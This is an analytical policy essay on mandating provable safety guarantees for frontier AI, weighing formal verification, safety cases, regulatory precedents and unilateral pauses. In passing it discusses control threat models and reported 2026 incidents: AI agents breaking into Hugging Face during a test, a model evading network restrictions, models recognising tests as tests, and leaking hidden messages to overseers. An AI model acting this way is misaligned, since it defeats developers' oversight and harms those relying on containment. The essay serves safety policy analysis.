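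The 25% estimate spread over ten years is about 2.8% a year, still some 230 times too high. Anyone who accepts the executives' estimates should therefore oppose releasing frontier models, even after counting very large benefits. Someone who thinks the yearly risk is one in 100,000 could reasonably allow their release. Measuring the capability gap more precisely wouldn't settle this disagreement, which is about the size of the risk. A separate objection is that a rule in one country may not lower the world's risk at all if rivals carry on without it.

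### A moratorium by another name

The companies say they can't meet any quantitative requirement on risk, so enacting one for frontier models now would stop their release. Some people ask for a halt openly. More than a thousand technologists and others signed a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, which the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman called "foolish". Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, want an international treaty to stop the race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. An October 2025 statement from the Future of Life Institute calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely.

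Russell signed that statement, but described it as a proposal to require adequate safety measures, not a moratorium in the usual sense. The proposals do end in different ways. A six-month pause ends on a set date regardless of what has been learned, and a prohibition that depends on scientific consensus ends when enough experts agree. Under Russell's rule, a single developer can end the halt for its own system by producing the required evidence. The first company to do so would have the market to itself, and Russell, like Tegmark and Omohundro, expects such rules to push developers into safety research.

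The rule would also let a company train a model it was barred from selling, use it internally and build its successor. If the danger is that a system escapes its developers' control, much of that danger arises before any sale. An open-ended moratorium on training would close this gap. Russell would require proof before release, but he also told the Senate that further development towards AGI with current methods presents an unacceptable risk.

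The view also faces a democratic objection. Legislators who vote for a "safety standard" may not realise that they are voting for a ban, and may repeal it once they find out. Honest drafters would state in the bill that no current frontier model could meet the standard.

When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for the industry to pace its progress, Russell compared merely slowing down to driving at a cliff at 40 miles an hour instead of 60, according to NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*. Russell wants a barrier across the track that developers may pass only after demonstrating the necessary safety properties, and he thinks Amodei's essay recognises the need for one.

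### Whether a safety case could meet the burden

Developers might not need a formal proof. In many dangerous industries, the operator submits a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 men in 1988, Britain began requiring offshore operators to write a safety case for each installation and have the regulator accept it before they run the platform. The evidence can include calculations, tests, maintenance records and emergency procedures, and a mathematical proof is allowed but not required.

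A 2024 paper on safety cases by Joshua Clymer and colleagues sorts arguments that an AI model is safe into four kinds. A developer can argue that the model is incapable of causing a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, that it can be trusted even though it is capable of causing one, or that a credible AI adviser judges it safe. Most safety cases would combine several of these arguments.

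In September 2026 OpenAI said it would require safety cases before its frontier training runs continue. This applies the burden of proof earlier than Russell's rule does, which helps cover the period between training and release. But unless an outside body has to accept the case, the company itself decides whether the case is good enough.

Safety cases could plausibly satisfy the milder limits. In the January webinar, Russell suggested that society might tolerate an AI impersonating a human about once a month. Three months of use without an impersonation would support a rate no higher than that at 95% confidence, as long as users' behavior doesn't change.

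Extinction is a much harder case, because nobody can measure its probability by experiment. A developer has to multiply the failure rates of its safeguards instead. Suppose, pessimistically, that a model attempts something catastrophic every year, and that four safeguards each fail to stop it one time in a hundred. If they fail independently, all four fail together once in 100 million attempts, which is exactly Russell's limit. Now suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that all four fail for the same reason, such as the model having recognised every test as a test. The yearly risk is then at least one in a thousand, or 100,000 times the limit, and adding a fifth safeguard of the same kind won't help.

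The same thing happens if reviewers have doubts about the argument as a whole. If they are 99% sure that it is sound, and the risk would be 10% a year if it weren't, they can't put the yearly risk below one in a thousand. A formal proof has the same weakness, because its world model may be wrong. I don't see how either method could currently show that a highly capable general-purpose model's yearly risk is as low as one in 100 million. Russell seems to agree. According to the webinar summary, he considers quantitative assessment impossible while nobody understands how large language models work. He adds that malicious users, unlike earthquakes, search for weaknesses.

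Aviation suggests that a regulator could accept less than proof of safety. Aircraft certifiers allow a catastrophic failure no more than about once in a billion flight hours, and engineers can estimate that rate for mechanical parts. For software, certifiers require a more rigorous development process when a fault would have worse consequences, but they don't assign a failure probability. This works partly because engineers have decades of experience with similar software, which AI developers lack.

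OpenAI's former safety lead has called for something closer to this practice, with "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" for frontier releases (Chen, 2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*). Such a rule could be demanding without stating a number. For now, the only convincing way to show that a model meets Russell's number is to argue that it is too weak to cause a catastrophe, so his requirement would allow modest systems and block the most capable ones.

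### Laws that demanded what industry couldn't yet do

Legislatures have sometimes set standards that no company could yet meet, in order to make companies invent a way. Lawyers call this technology-forcing regulation. The best-known example is the US Clean Air Act of 1970, which required new cars to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons by the 1975 model year, and 90% less nitrogen oxides by 1976. Senator Edmund Muskie, the law's main champion, took a position close to Russell's "so be it" when he told the Senate that industries might have to do what seemed impossible at the time.

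The Act did, however, let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) suspend the standards for one year if a carmaker showed, among other things, that it had tried in good faith and that effective technology wasn't available. The carmakers applied for a suspension, and the agency's head, William Ruckelshaus, refused in May 1972. They sued, and in February 1973 a federal appeals court sent the decision back to him. The judges reasoned that wrongly refusing a delay could disrupt a huge industry, while wrongly granting one would do relatively little harm to air quality. They also wanted the agency to justify its prediction that the technology would be ready. Because the economic stakes were so high, the court shifted part of the burden of proof from the companies, where Congress had placed it, to the regulator.

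Ruckelshaus granted the one-year delay in April 1973, but set interim limits strict enough to put catalytic converters on most new American cars in 1975. A converter passes exhaust over a catalyst that turns pollutants into less harmful gases. Lead ruins the catalyst, so the EPA also made larger petrol stations sell unleaded fuel. After further delays, the full hydrocarbon limit took effect in 1980 and the carbon monoxide limit in 1981, five and six years late. Congress loosened the nitrogen oxide limit in 1977, and new cars did not have to meet the original limit until 1994.

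The law succeeded, though well behind schedule. It limited emissions without prescribing a device, which let Honda meet the 1975 standards early with a redesigned engine and no converter. David van Weel, a NATO official, objected at a 2023 conference that rules based on today's AI would be obsolete in two years. That is a fair objection to rules that prescribe particular safeguards, but it applies much less to a limit on outcomes.

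California's mandate for zero-emission cars was less successful. In 1990 the state's air regulator ordered the largest carmakers to make zero-emission vehicles 2% of their sales in the state by 1998, 5% by 2001 and 10% by 2003. In practice this meant battery cars. An expert panel reported in 1995 that suitable batteries would not be ready in time, and in 1996 the regulator dropped the requirements for the years before 2003. Carmakers then sued over the 2003 requirement, and the regulator rewrote it to give credit for hybrids and other cleaner cars. General Motors took back most of the electric cars it had leased and crushed them. By 2023 about a quarter of new cars sold in California were plug-in models, so the regulator was right about the technology's potential but expected it some twenty years too early.

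| Condition | Car exhaust, 1970 | Zero-emission cars, 1990 | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The regulator can measure compliance | Yes, in grams per mile | Yes, by counting sales | For some red lines, but not for extinction risk |
| A promising technology exists when the law passes | Yes, catalysts | Only with poor batteries | For narrow systems |
| Someone profits from solving the problem | Catalyst makers and Honda | Few companies at first | Plausibly, makers of verification tools |
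| Partial success is useful | Yes | Yes | For misuse and hacking, but less clearly for loss of control |
| Companies can't easily avoid the market | Yes | Mostly | Uncertain, since people can copy models across borders |

The second condition seems to me the most important, because it is the clearest difference between the two car laws. By that test, requiring verified controllers for power grids looks like the 1970 law, and requiring verified general-purpose assistants looks like California's 1990 mandate or worse. The engineers in California knew what a good battery would do, but nobody has a specification for a safe assistant, so a developer can't tell how close it is to building one.

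Both car laws also gave companies years to comply and let them keep selling the old product in the meantime. If the executives' 25% risk is spread evenly over ten years, a five-year lead time carries about a 13% chance of extinction, so anyone who accepts their estimates can't consistently offer AI developers the same terms and would have to stop them now. Legislators who think the risk is far smaller could set a deadline. They would do best to start with behaviour that a regulator can already test for, such as breaking into other computers, and to write the suspension clause narrowly, since the companies will certainly use it.

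## The view that the guarantees on offer do not cover the main risks

Dalrymple and colleagues expect guaranteed systems to compete, and Russell would insist on proof even if they couldn't. Both assume that a guarantee would cover the dangers that make people want a law. Several critics doubt this, including some who favor formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves mathematically what a program will do. They expect any proof about a powerful AI system to leave out most of the ways it could cause a disaster. If they are right, the capability gap is secondary, because even a small sacrifice in capability would add little safety.

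### A proof about symbols

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson first points out that no drone comes with a proof that it can't crash, and no DNA synthesiser with a proof that nobody can make smallpox with it. He argues that such proofs would be very valuable even without advanced AI, so if they were remotely practical, we would already know of several.

Dickson's best example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a tool called PropCheck to verify that the landing software would not fail because of its own bugs. The proof did not cover the descent or a short circuit in the lander's computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20% of the failure risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would lower the chance of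 failure from about 50% to about 40%.

Proving something about the world requires describing the relevant part of it in symbols and rules, and Dickson thinks physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules. Even for self-driving cars, engineers can prove things only about rough models of the road.

The dangers people fear most are much harder to model than a road. If a regulator wanted proof that a new virus was harmless, Dickson thinks the only precise method would be to simulate the virus in a human body over several years. In 2022, researchers in Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of one cell, which was chosen for its simplicity and had two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. With a chatbot, the modeller wouldn't know which minds to simulate, since the user might post the answer online or put it in a political speech. The modeller would also need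 a definition of misinformation that covers a genuine photograph shown in a misleading context.

Even a perfect set of rules needs accurate starting data. In 2024 scientists at Google finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate a whole brain would fill about 1.4 billion one-terabyte drives.

Dickson accepts that AI will get better at finding proofs, but he thinks the larger obstacles are the models and the data, on which experts have already spent millions of hours. AI that matched human experts would in effect add more of them, and he doubts that even several orders of magnitude more would be enough. AI far beyond human experts might overcome these obstacles, but by then the guarantees would be too late.

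Dickson also points out that a buyer with a valid proof about a DNA synthesiser would still have to know that the proof describes the machine on the bench, down to the wiring. Someone using a chatbot over the internet can't check this at all. He concludes that guarantees would require continuous physical inspection, which frontier developers are unlikely to accept. He still wants engineers to verify the code that runs power plants and water treatment works.

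### Moving the problem

Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a software-testing tool with about a million users, and declined an offer to co-author the GS AI paper. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he argues that nobody can usefully reason about a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. Computers round these numbers, and treating them as exact would simplify a proof but make it irrelevant, because rounding does cause faults.

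This is true but mostly irrelevant. In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Nora Ammann largely agrees with him about weights. She replies that GS AI doesn't seek guarantees about large models, because the verifier checks what those models propose to do.

His objection to world models is more serious. He says that someone who proves a system safe relative to a world model has only moved the problem, because they must now convince everyone that the model matches reality. He would rather they spent the time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking directly whether it would.

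He illustrates this with DNA synthesis. As he reads Tegmark and Omohundro, a synthesiser would have to prove that each sequence it makes is safe for humans. He says this proof would need quantum chemistry and something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. By his account, about 40% of the RNA in people is unknown, and biologists recently found that some of it assembles itself into rectangles in the gut but have little idea why.

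Steve Omohundro answered in a comment under Ammann's reply that he and Tegmark had proposed something more modest. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine makes nothing else, even when a hostile AI gives the orders. This guarantee would be useful and far easier to prove, but the board would still have to decide, without a proof, which sequences are harmless. A strict list would also obstruct research, which often needs new sequences.

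Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for making AI itself safe. He doubts that ordinary software will outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best, so people will still need a way to handle the risks of the machine learning systems that remain. He also thinks that an AI which only answers questions won't stay that way, because a user can ask it what a robot should do next, pass the answer to the robot and repeat the process automatically. To deal with this, Omohundro would rely on the proof-checking hardware that he and Tegmark proposed.

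### Models that err on the safe side

The most effective reply to both critics is that a model can be useful without being exact. Ammann gives the example of a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, which can be right even if no one knows the temperature. In logicians' terms, a safety guarantee needs a model that is sound, meaning that everything it implies is true, but the model doesn't have to be complete, meaning that it implies everything that is true.

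In the simplest case, let M be the set of futures that the model allows and R the set that could happen. If M contains all of R, and the verifier shows that no future in M breaks the specification, then no future in R breaks it. The extra futures in M may reduce performance, like the reserve generators in the grid example, but they don't make the system less safe.

The same reasoning answers much of Dickson's objection about starting data. Omohundro, commenting on Dickson's essay, used the example of a weight on a spring. If the weight has mass m and speed v, the spring has stiffness k, and x is the distance from the resting point, the total energy E = ½kx² + ½mv² stays constant. The weight can never move further than √(2E/k) from its resting point, so an upper limit on E is enough to bound its position indefinitely, with no need to simulate the motion or know where the weight started.

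Omohundro also pointed to the world's five million bridges. Engineers follow design rules instead of simulating each bridge atom by atom, and a computer could check a proof that a design obeys those rules. This is a good answer to the claim that nobody can have strong assurance about physical objects. But the proof shows only that the design follows the rules, and nobody has comparable rules for a general-purpose AI.

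Ammann tries the method on Dickson's virus. To guarantee that a virus can't infect people, she would check whether any pairing of a viral protein with a protein on the surface of human cells could let the virus in. Each check involves a patch of membrane about 100 nanometres in radius, so it doesn't require simulating a whole body. The test is cautious, so it would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies. She admits that her wider plan for screening DNA is too hard for current technology. The test would also pass a virus that destroys wheat, and it wouldn't cover bacteria such as cholera's, which poison people without entering their cells.

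Dickson says that advocates mostly want to guarantee failure rates of zero. That is an unfair description of the GS AI paper, in which verifiers can also issue bounds on a probability. He adds that any guarantee would last only a short time. Ammann replies that a short guarantee can be enough if there is a reliable backup. The verifier shows only that, over the next couple of steps, the backup could still bring the system back to safety, and it repeats the check as the system runs. This works for a power grid, which has safe states to return to, but not for a pathogen that is already spreading or a model that has copied itself to computers abroad.

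### What the replies concede

Ammann doesn't think GS AI is a promising way to build safe chatbots, because natural language is too open to specify. She recommends it where the science is solid and the system isn't chaotic, as with electrical grids and supply chains. For a dangerous general-purpose model, she proposes containment, in which the model may answer only if it proves that its answer is the only correct one. It can then only give that answer or decline, so its choice conveys at most one bit of information and leaves no room for a hidden message.

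One sceptic asked how anyone could build a cautious model of human psychology to prove that an AI won't manipulate people. Another commenter's interpretation was that people are safe from fewer than N bits of hostile communication, for some unknown N, and the commenter noted that the AI could leak more information through how long it takes to answer. Ordinary English carries roughly one bit per letter, so a 200-word reply from a chatbot contains about a thousand bits. A system that followed Ammann's rule could be extremely useful to a mathematician but couldn't hold a conversation.

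A commenter on Dickson's essay who strongly supports verified software pointed out a related difficulty. Engineers can plausibly prove that a program resists attack, because they know the program, but proving that it won't damage anything else is much harder. A series of innocent-looking requests might trigger an undiscovered bug in a stranger's database, and to rule that out, the proof would have to cover every system the program might reach.

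*Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024) proposes starting with the targets of attacks. AI would replace insecure software and chips with verified versions, so that fewer attacks succeed, whoever launches them. This avoids having to model everything a frontier system might do. It also implies a different law, because the duty to provide proofs would fall on power companies and makers of DNA synthesisers, and perhaps not on frontier developers at all.

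Dickson's objections about complete rules and exact data therefore don't rule out guarantees for well-understood physical systems. His objection that the worst threats are too hard to specify still largely holds, and Ammann accepts it for chatbots. Matching a proof to a machine is an engineering problem. Ammann would use cryptography to tie each certificate to a particular system, but this requires tamper-proof hardware.

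### A wager on a lock

Goldhaber and Omohundro's list of projects includes a mechanical lock that provably can't be picked. Hatfield-Dodds called it "a beautifully compact crux for the overall approach" and offered to bet against it. A co-author of the GS AI paper accepted, staking $1,000 against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000.

Hatfield-Dodds wins if nobody has produced a verified lock design and at least three matching copies by the end of 2026, or if someone picks the lock. He loses if experts have made credible attempts to pick it by the end of 2027 and failed. The design must allow at least a thousand different keys, and the lock-pickers get to study it in advance. At the bet's odds, he breaks even if he wins ten times out of eleven, so he must be more than about 91% confident of winning.

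The bet is a good test because a lock has few parts, obeys familiar mechanics and has one purpose. If verification fails for a lock, nobody should expect it to work for biology. Success would be less informative about frontier AI, although it would refute the claim that nothing meaningful can be proved about a physical device. Even with a lock, the commenters immediately ran into the problem of specification. One asked whether using a custom device to open the lock in some way nobody has thought of would count as picking.

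Hatfield-Dodds was still unconvinced after Ammann's reply. He called GS AI "vaporware" and complained that advocates point to closed, well-understood domains to argue that it is feasible, but to powerful near-future AI to argue that it is important. He also thinks developers who really had a guarantee would not need to monitor their system for surprises. This second objection is a little harsh, since monitoring is a way to check the assumptions behind the proof. But the complaint about switching domains seems fair, and a legislature should ask which kind of system an advocate has in mind.

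### A theorem about safety, trust and generality

A more abstract objection is that safety and full generality are logically incompatible. In *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove a version of this, showing that no system can be safe, trusted and an AGI under their strict definitions. A system is safe if it never makes a false claim, although it may answer "don't know". It is trusted if people assume that it is safe. It is an AGI only if it has some chance of solving each problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

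The proof adapts arguments by Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing. Suppose an AI system A judges whether programs always finish, and assume for simplicity that A always answers and gives the same answer each time. Let G be a program that queries A about whether G always finishes, then runs forever if A answers yes and stops otherwise.

If A answered yes, G would run forever and the answer would be false. A safe system never makes false claims, so A doesn't answer yes, and G stops. Anyone who trusts A can conclude from this that G always finishes, but A can never give that answer. A person can therefore provably solve a problem that A can't, so A is not an AGI. Someone who doubted that A was safe couldn't reach this conclusion, because they couldn't rule out a false yes.

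A developer could build a new system that answers correctly about G, but the same trick would produce another program that defeats the new system. Panigrahy and Sharan extend the theorem to planning and to finding routes through networks. They also show that for any time limit T, there is a puzzle of that size that A can't solve in much less than T steps, even though a person has a short proof of the answer.

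They then relax the definition of safety to allow for probabilities. If A answers "halts" with probability p above zero, the program must halt with a probability within 0.25 of p, and the same goes for "does not halt". For any such system that always finishes, some program halts at least 99% of the time, but A always answers "don't know" about it. In the proof, this program runs A repeatedly to find out how it tends to answer.

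Both versions of the theorem require A to be right, or roughly right, about every program. A regulator's guarantee would instead limit how often a system causes a stated harm, such as a blackout, and would tolerate rare failures. If A may be wrong once in a billion questions, G might be the question it gets wrong, so the argument fails because nobody can use A's safety to prove that G stops.

The problems that A can't solve are also contrived, and Panigrahy and Sharan say that A could still solve a vast number of interesting ones. People have a similar limit. Alice can't truthfully say "Alice will never say this sentence", though everyone else can, and this doesn't make her a worse engineer. The theorem is a good reason not to promise perfect truthfulness from a fully general system, but it gives very little reason to oppose a limit on the frequency of specific harms.

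### Proofs of the wrong thing

Verified software provides better evidence about what can go wrong. Software is the easiest thing to prove claims about, because a program already consists of symbols, but a certificate can still mislead people about the product they are using.

*Formally Verified Code* (Bowne and Spindler, 2026) discusses lean-zip, a data-compression program that AI agents had proved correct. Testers then used Anthropic's Claude to test it on unusual inputs and found two bugs in 105 million runs, both outside the verified code. The proof held, but anyone who took "formally verified" to describe the whole program would have been wrong.

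A mistake in the specification is worse, because the code is then proved to match the mistake. Symbolic Software (2026) reported three bugs in libcrux, a library of verified cryptographic code. Two were in the mathematical specification of ML-KEM, a method for agreeing on secret keys that is designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. The third was in a proof that, according to Symbolic Software, the documentation described as complete. This is one side's account of a bitter dispute with the library's developers, who had said that nobody had found bugs in the verified code.

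A proof about a formal model may also fail to cover the software people run. *btc-verified* (2026), a project to formalise the rules of Bitcoin, describes its code as "structurally incapable of giving guarantees" about Bitcoin Core, the software that production systems treat as the standard. To apply its proofs to Bitcoin Core, someone would have to specify what Bitcoin Core does and prove that the project's code behaves identically.

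Language models wrote most of the proofs for *libshrincs* (2026), an implementation of a signature scheme intended for Bitcoin. Because a computer checks the proofs, human reviewers can focus on whether the definitions capture the intended scheme and security property, and whether the theorem gives a useful bound. This fits Dickson's prediction that AI would help more with proofs than with specifications. Cryptographers broadly agree on what a secure signature is, but reviewers of a frontier model would have to judge definitions of manipulation or loss of control, on which there is no such agreement.

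### What a mandate would buy

In Dickson's Mars example, a guarantee removes a fifth of the total risk and leaves the rest. To reduce a risk a hundredfold, a guarantee has to cover 99% of it. Nobody knows what share a guarantee would cover for a frontier model, but for a general-purpose assistant it is probably small, because so much of the danger comes from what people do with its answers.

A legal requirement could also lead developers to make worse choices about what to prove, because a company that needs a certificate to sell its model has a strong incentive to pick the specification that is easiest to satisfy. Each property in the middle column below would be worth having, and some may soon be practical to prove, but none rules out the danger on its left.

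| Danger | What a company might prove | How the harm could still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogen | A DNA synthesiser makes only sequences on an approved list | A chatbot advises someone who owns an older machine |
| Cyberattack | A power station's control software has no memory errors | A model tricks an employee into revealing a password |
| Loss of control | A gatekeeper checks every command a model sends to the grid | The model persuades an engineer to run its code elsewhere |
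| Misinformation | A chatbot never repeats a claim on a list of known falsehoods | It writes a misleading caption for a genuine photograph |

A requirement would then have considerable drawbacks and little benefit. Companies would move skilled staff from threat modelling to proofs, and the public might worry less because of a certificate. One researcher who works on GS AI, commenting on Ammann's reply, called the name a misnomer because he sees the approach as one imperfect layer of protection among several. A statute that used the word "guarantee" would make people more likely to misunderstand this.

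Hatfield-Dodds still thinks developers need suitably high assurance before they develop or deploy systems that could cause a catastrophe. He expects that assurance to come from tests and experiments alongside formal verification. He also argues that safety is a property of the whole system, including the people and institutions around the machine. He suggests trying to write a specification for a biology laboratory that blocks dangerous outcomes without blocking the work of Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who studies such dangers.

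A law could account for this by having the regulator, rather than the developer, decide which threats a developer must address. The developer would then address each threat with a proof where one is available and with other evidence where it isn't, and a proof about one threat would not count as evidence about another. Regulators could check a proposed specification by taking a disaster the law already names, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, and asking whether it would violate the specification. If a chatbot could talk someone through the whole process without violating the specification, the certificate should not count as evidence of safety against that threat, however rigorous the proof.

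## The view that one country or company cannot bear the cost alone

Some opponents of a guarantee requirement agree that frontier AI is dangerous and would like everyone to slow down. They object to one country or company slowing down alone, because less careful developers could then take the lead.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the yearly risk of a catastrophe is 1% when a careful AI company leads and 4% when its careless rival leads. If the careful company leads 70% of the time, the average risk is 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 4% = 1.9%. Now suppose a rule that binds only the careful company halves the risk from its systems to 0.5%, but slows it so much that it leads only 30% of the time. The rule raises the average risk to 0.3 × 0.5% + 0.7 × 4% = 2.95%, even though it makes the careful company safer.

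Even if the careful company's systems carried no risk at all, the average risk would still be 2.8%, and this rule would not make the world safer. It would do so only if the careful company stayed in the lead more than about 52% of the time.

The calculation assumes that only the leader's systems matter. It understates the case for slowing down if every powerful system adds to the danger, or if the careful company's progress spurs its rival on. But a careful developer can still sincerely hold the objection.

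### Rival companies and rival countries

Anthropic applies this argument to companies in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose the ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic adds that this hasn't happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

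This is a good argument against relying on one company's promise, but a weak one against a national law. A law covering every company that sells frontier models in the United States would impose the same duty on Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Anthropic similarly thinks third parties should probably govern all the relevant developers, deciding who must argue that their systems are safe and whether the arguments are good enough. That is fairly close to Russell's licensing proposal, although Anthropic asks for a "strong argument" rather than a number.

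The geopolitical version is harder to answer, because an American law doesn't bind Chinese companies at home. In a paper on how AI competition might look in 2028, Anthropic writes that "Democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI development and deployment." Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. His other reasons are that AI will bring great benefits and that he believes people can build it safely. Both would still apply if China agreed to stop, so a treaty alone might not persuade him to support a pause.

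Whether the United States could bear the cost alone depends heavily on the size of its lead. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander starts from a tenfold American advantage in computing power and estimates that safety advocates' concrete demands would reduce it by perhaps 1–2%. A 2% reduction would leave a 9.8-fold advantage. Even a safety measure that added 20% to the cost of all American AI computing would leave the advantage at about 8.3-fold.

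His estimate is persuasive about audits and incident reports, but it doesn't apply to a guarantee requirement. If a verifier can certify only narrow systems, extra computing power doesn't help an American company release a general-purpose one. The cost would then depend on the capability gap, which could be far larger than 2%.

In *America First*, the newsletter writer mtslive thinks it very plausible that coordinated pacing by American companies would also hold back open models elsewhere, and that companies could delay public releases without slowing their internal research nearly as much. Coordination among American companies alone might then preserve their lead, though the writer calls this speculation. Delaying releases would also do little to address the concerns of people who worry most about what companies do with a model before release.

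### What companies have promised, and on what conditions

Until February 2026, Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company then revised its policy to drop the commitment to pause, without lowering any of its existing protections, and turned some of its more burdensome plans into recommendations for the whole industry. The version in force since 8 July 2026 keeps these changes.

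Anthropic still promises to delay developing and deploying "highly capable" models in two situations. Such a model could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or doubles the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, though it may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its competitors can already make such arguments, Anthropic will wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

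That leaves out a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is the situation that worries people who make the competition objection. Anthropic doesn't promise to delay in that case. Since April its policy has made clear that the company may pause in other circumstances too, and the current text says it would "strongly consider" doing so, but a regulator couldn't enforce that.

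Some people had understood the old policy as a promise that would hold under pressure. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post about the change, recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to change course. If the employees believed this, as they may well have, the episode is evidence that even a company with unusually strong views on safety will rewrite a burdensome promise when it expects rivals not to match it.

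OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, has a narrower clause. The company may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed and check that relaxing its requirements wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than its rival's.

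The check on overall risk gets easier to pass as rivals' protections get weaker. If another company has already released a model that helps people break into computers, a second such model adds less danger than the first did. Suppose OpenAI's protections score 60 on some scale and a careless rival's protections score 20. The clause could allow OpenAI to drop to 21, and other companies with similar clauses could then lower their protections too.

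OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework, so the clause may change. Google DeepMind set a looser condition in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said its own adoption of them might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

A legislature could add a competitor clause to a guarantee requirement, for example one that suspends the duty if a foreign company releases a comparable unverified model. That would limit the cost of acting alone. But whether American safety law applied would then depend on the least careful foreign developer, and American companies would have an incentive to look for evidence of carelessness abroad.

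### What the pauses of 2026 cost

In 2026 the two leading American developers both slowed down without waiting for a law. In July, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI separately found early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the highest level of cyberattack ability in the company's framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the break-in and this evidence as reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards.

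OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks and held back larger training runs for longer. This may have been the first time a frontier developer committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's new monitoring also required about 20% more computing, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

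Anthropic didn't follow at first. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic argued its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that would call for such a pause. But by the end of August, Anthropic had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks after incidents of its own.

On 20 September a research model that OpenAI was training got around its network restrictions and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, that its new requirements, including safety cases, slow its releases.

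On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve its security and alignment work. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that the company is moving well over 100 people into security, alignment and monitoring, and may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Eadicicco's (2026) *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models.

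| Pause | Known cost | What the main rival did |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Two weeks of some frontier training, longer for the largest runs, and about 20% more computing for monitoring | Anthropic said it had no need to pause, then paused its riskier training environments |
| OpenAI, from 20 September | 11 days without training or evaluating its most capable models | Anthropic delayed a training run two months later, but not in response to an incident |
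| OpenAI, autumn | A finished model kept from the public | Anthropic later held back some models too |
| Anthropic, from November | At least six weeks, and well over 100 staff moved to safety and security work | Too early to tell in early December |

The pauses are good evidence against the claim that no company can slow down alone. Both companies paused while a close rival kept working, though the delays were short. In an essay passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei describes American frontier companies as rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead, and about 12% to 23% of a lead of six to twelve months.

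A guarantee requirement for general-purpose models could delay releases by years, because nobody knows how to meet it. OpenAI's two training stoppages in July and September totaled 25 days. The companies also chose when to pause and which work to exempt, and Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research during the delay. OpenAI had embarrassing incidents to deal with and might have lost the time anyway. The pauses support modest duties, such as a few weeks of extra testing, much more than they support a rule that would keep the leading models off the market.

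### Whether rivals follow

Amodei has long argued that a careful company can lead its rivals to raise their standards, which he calls a "race to the top". For example, when candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done this, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

Outside evaluators are the best recent example. In September, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to giving independent assessors the kind of ongoing access that employees have. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon promised the same. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations that have begun this work at the company.

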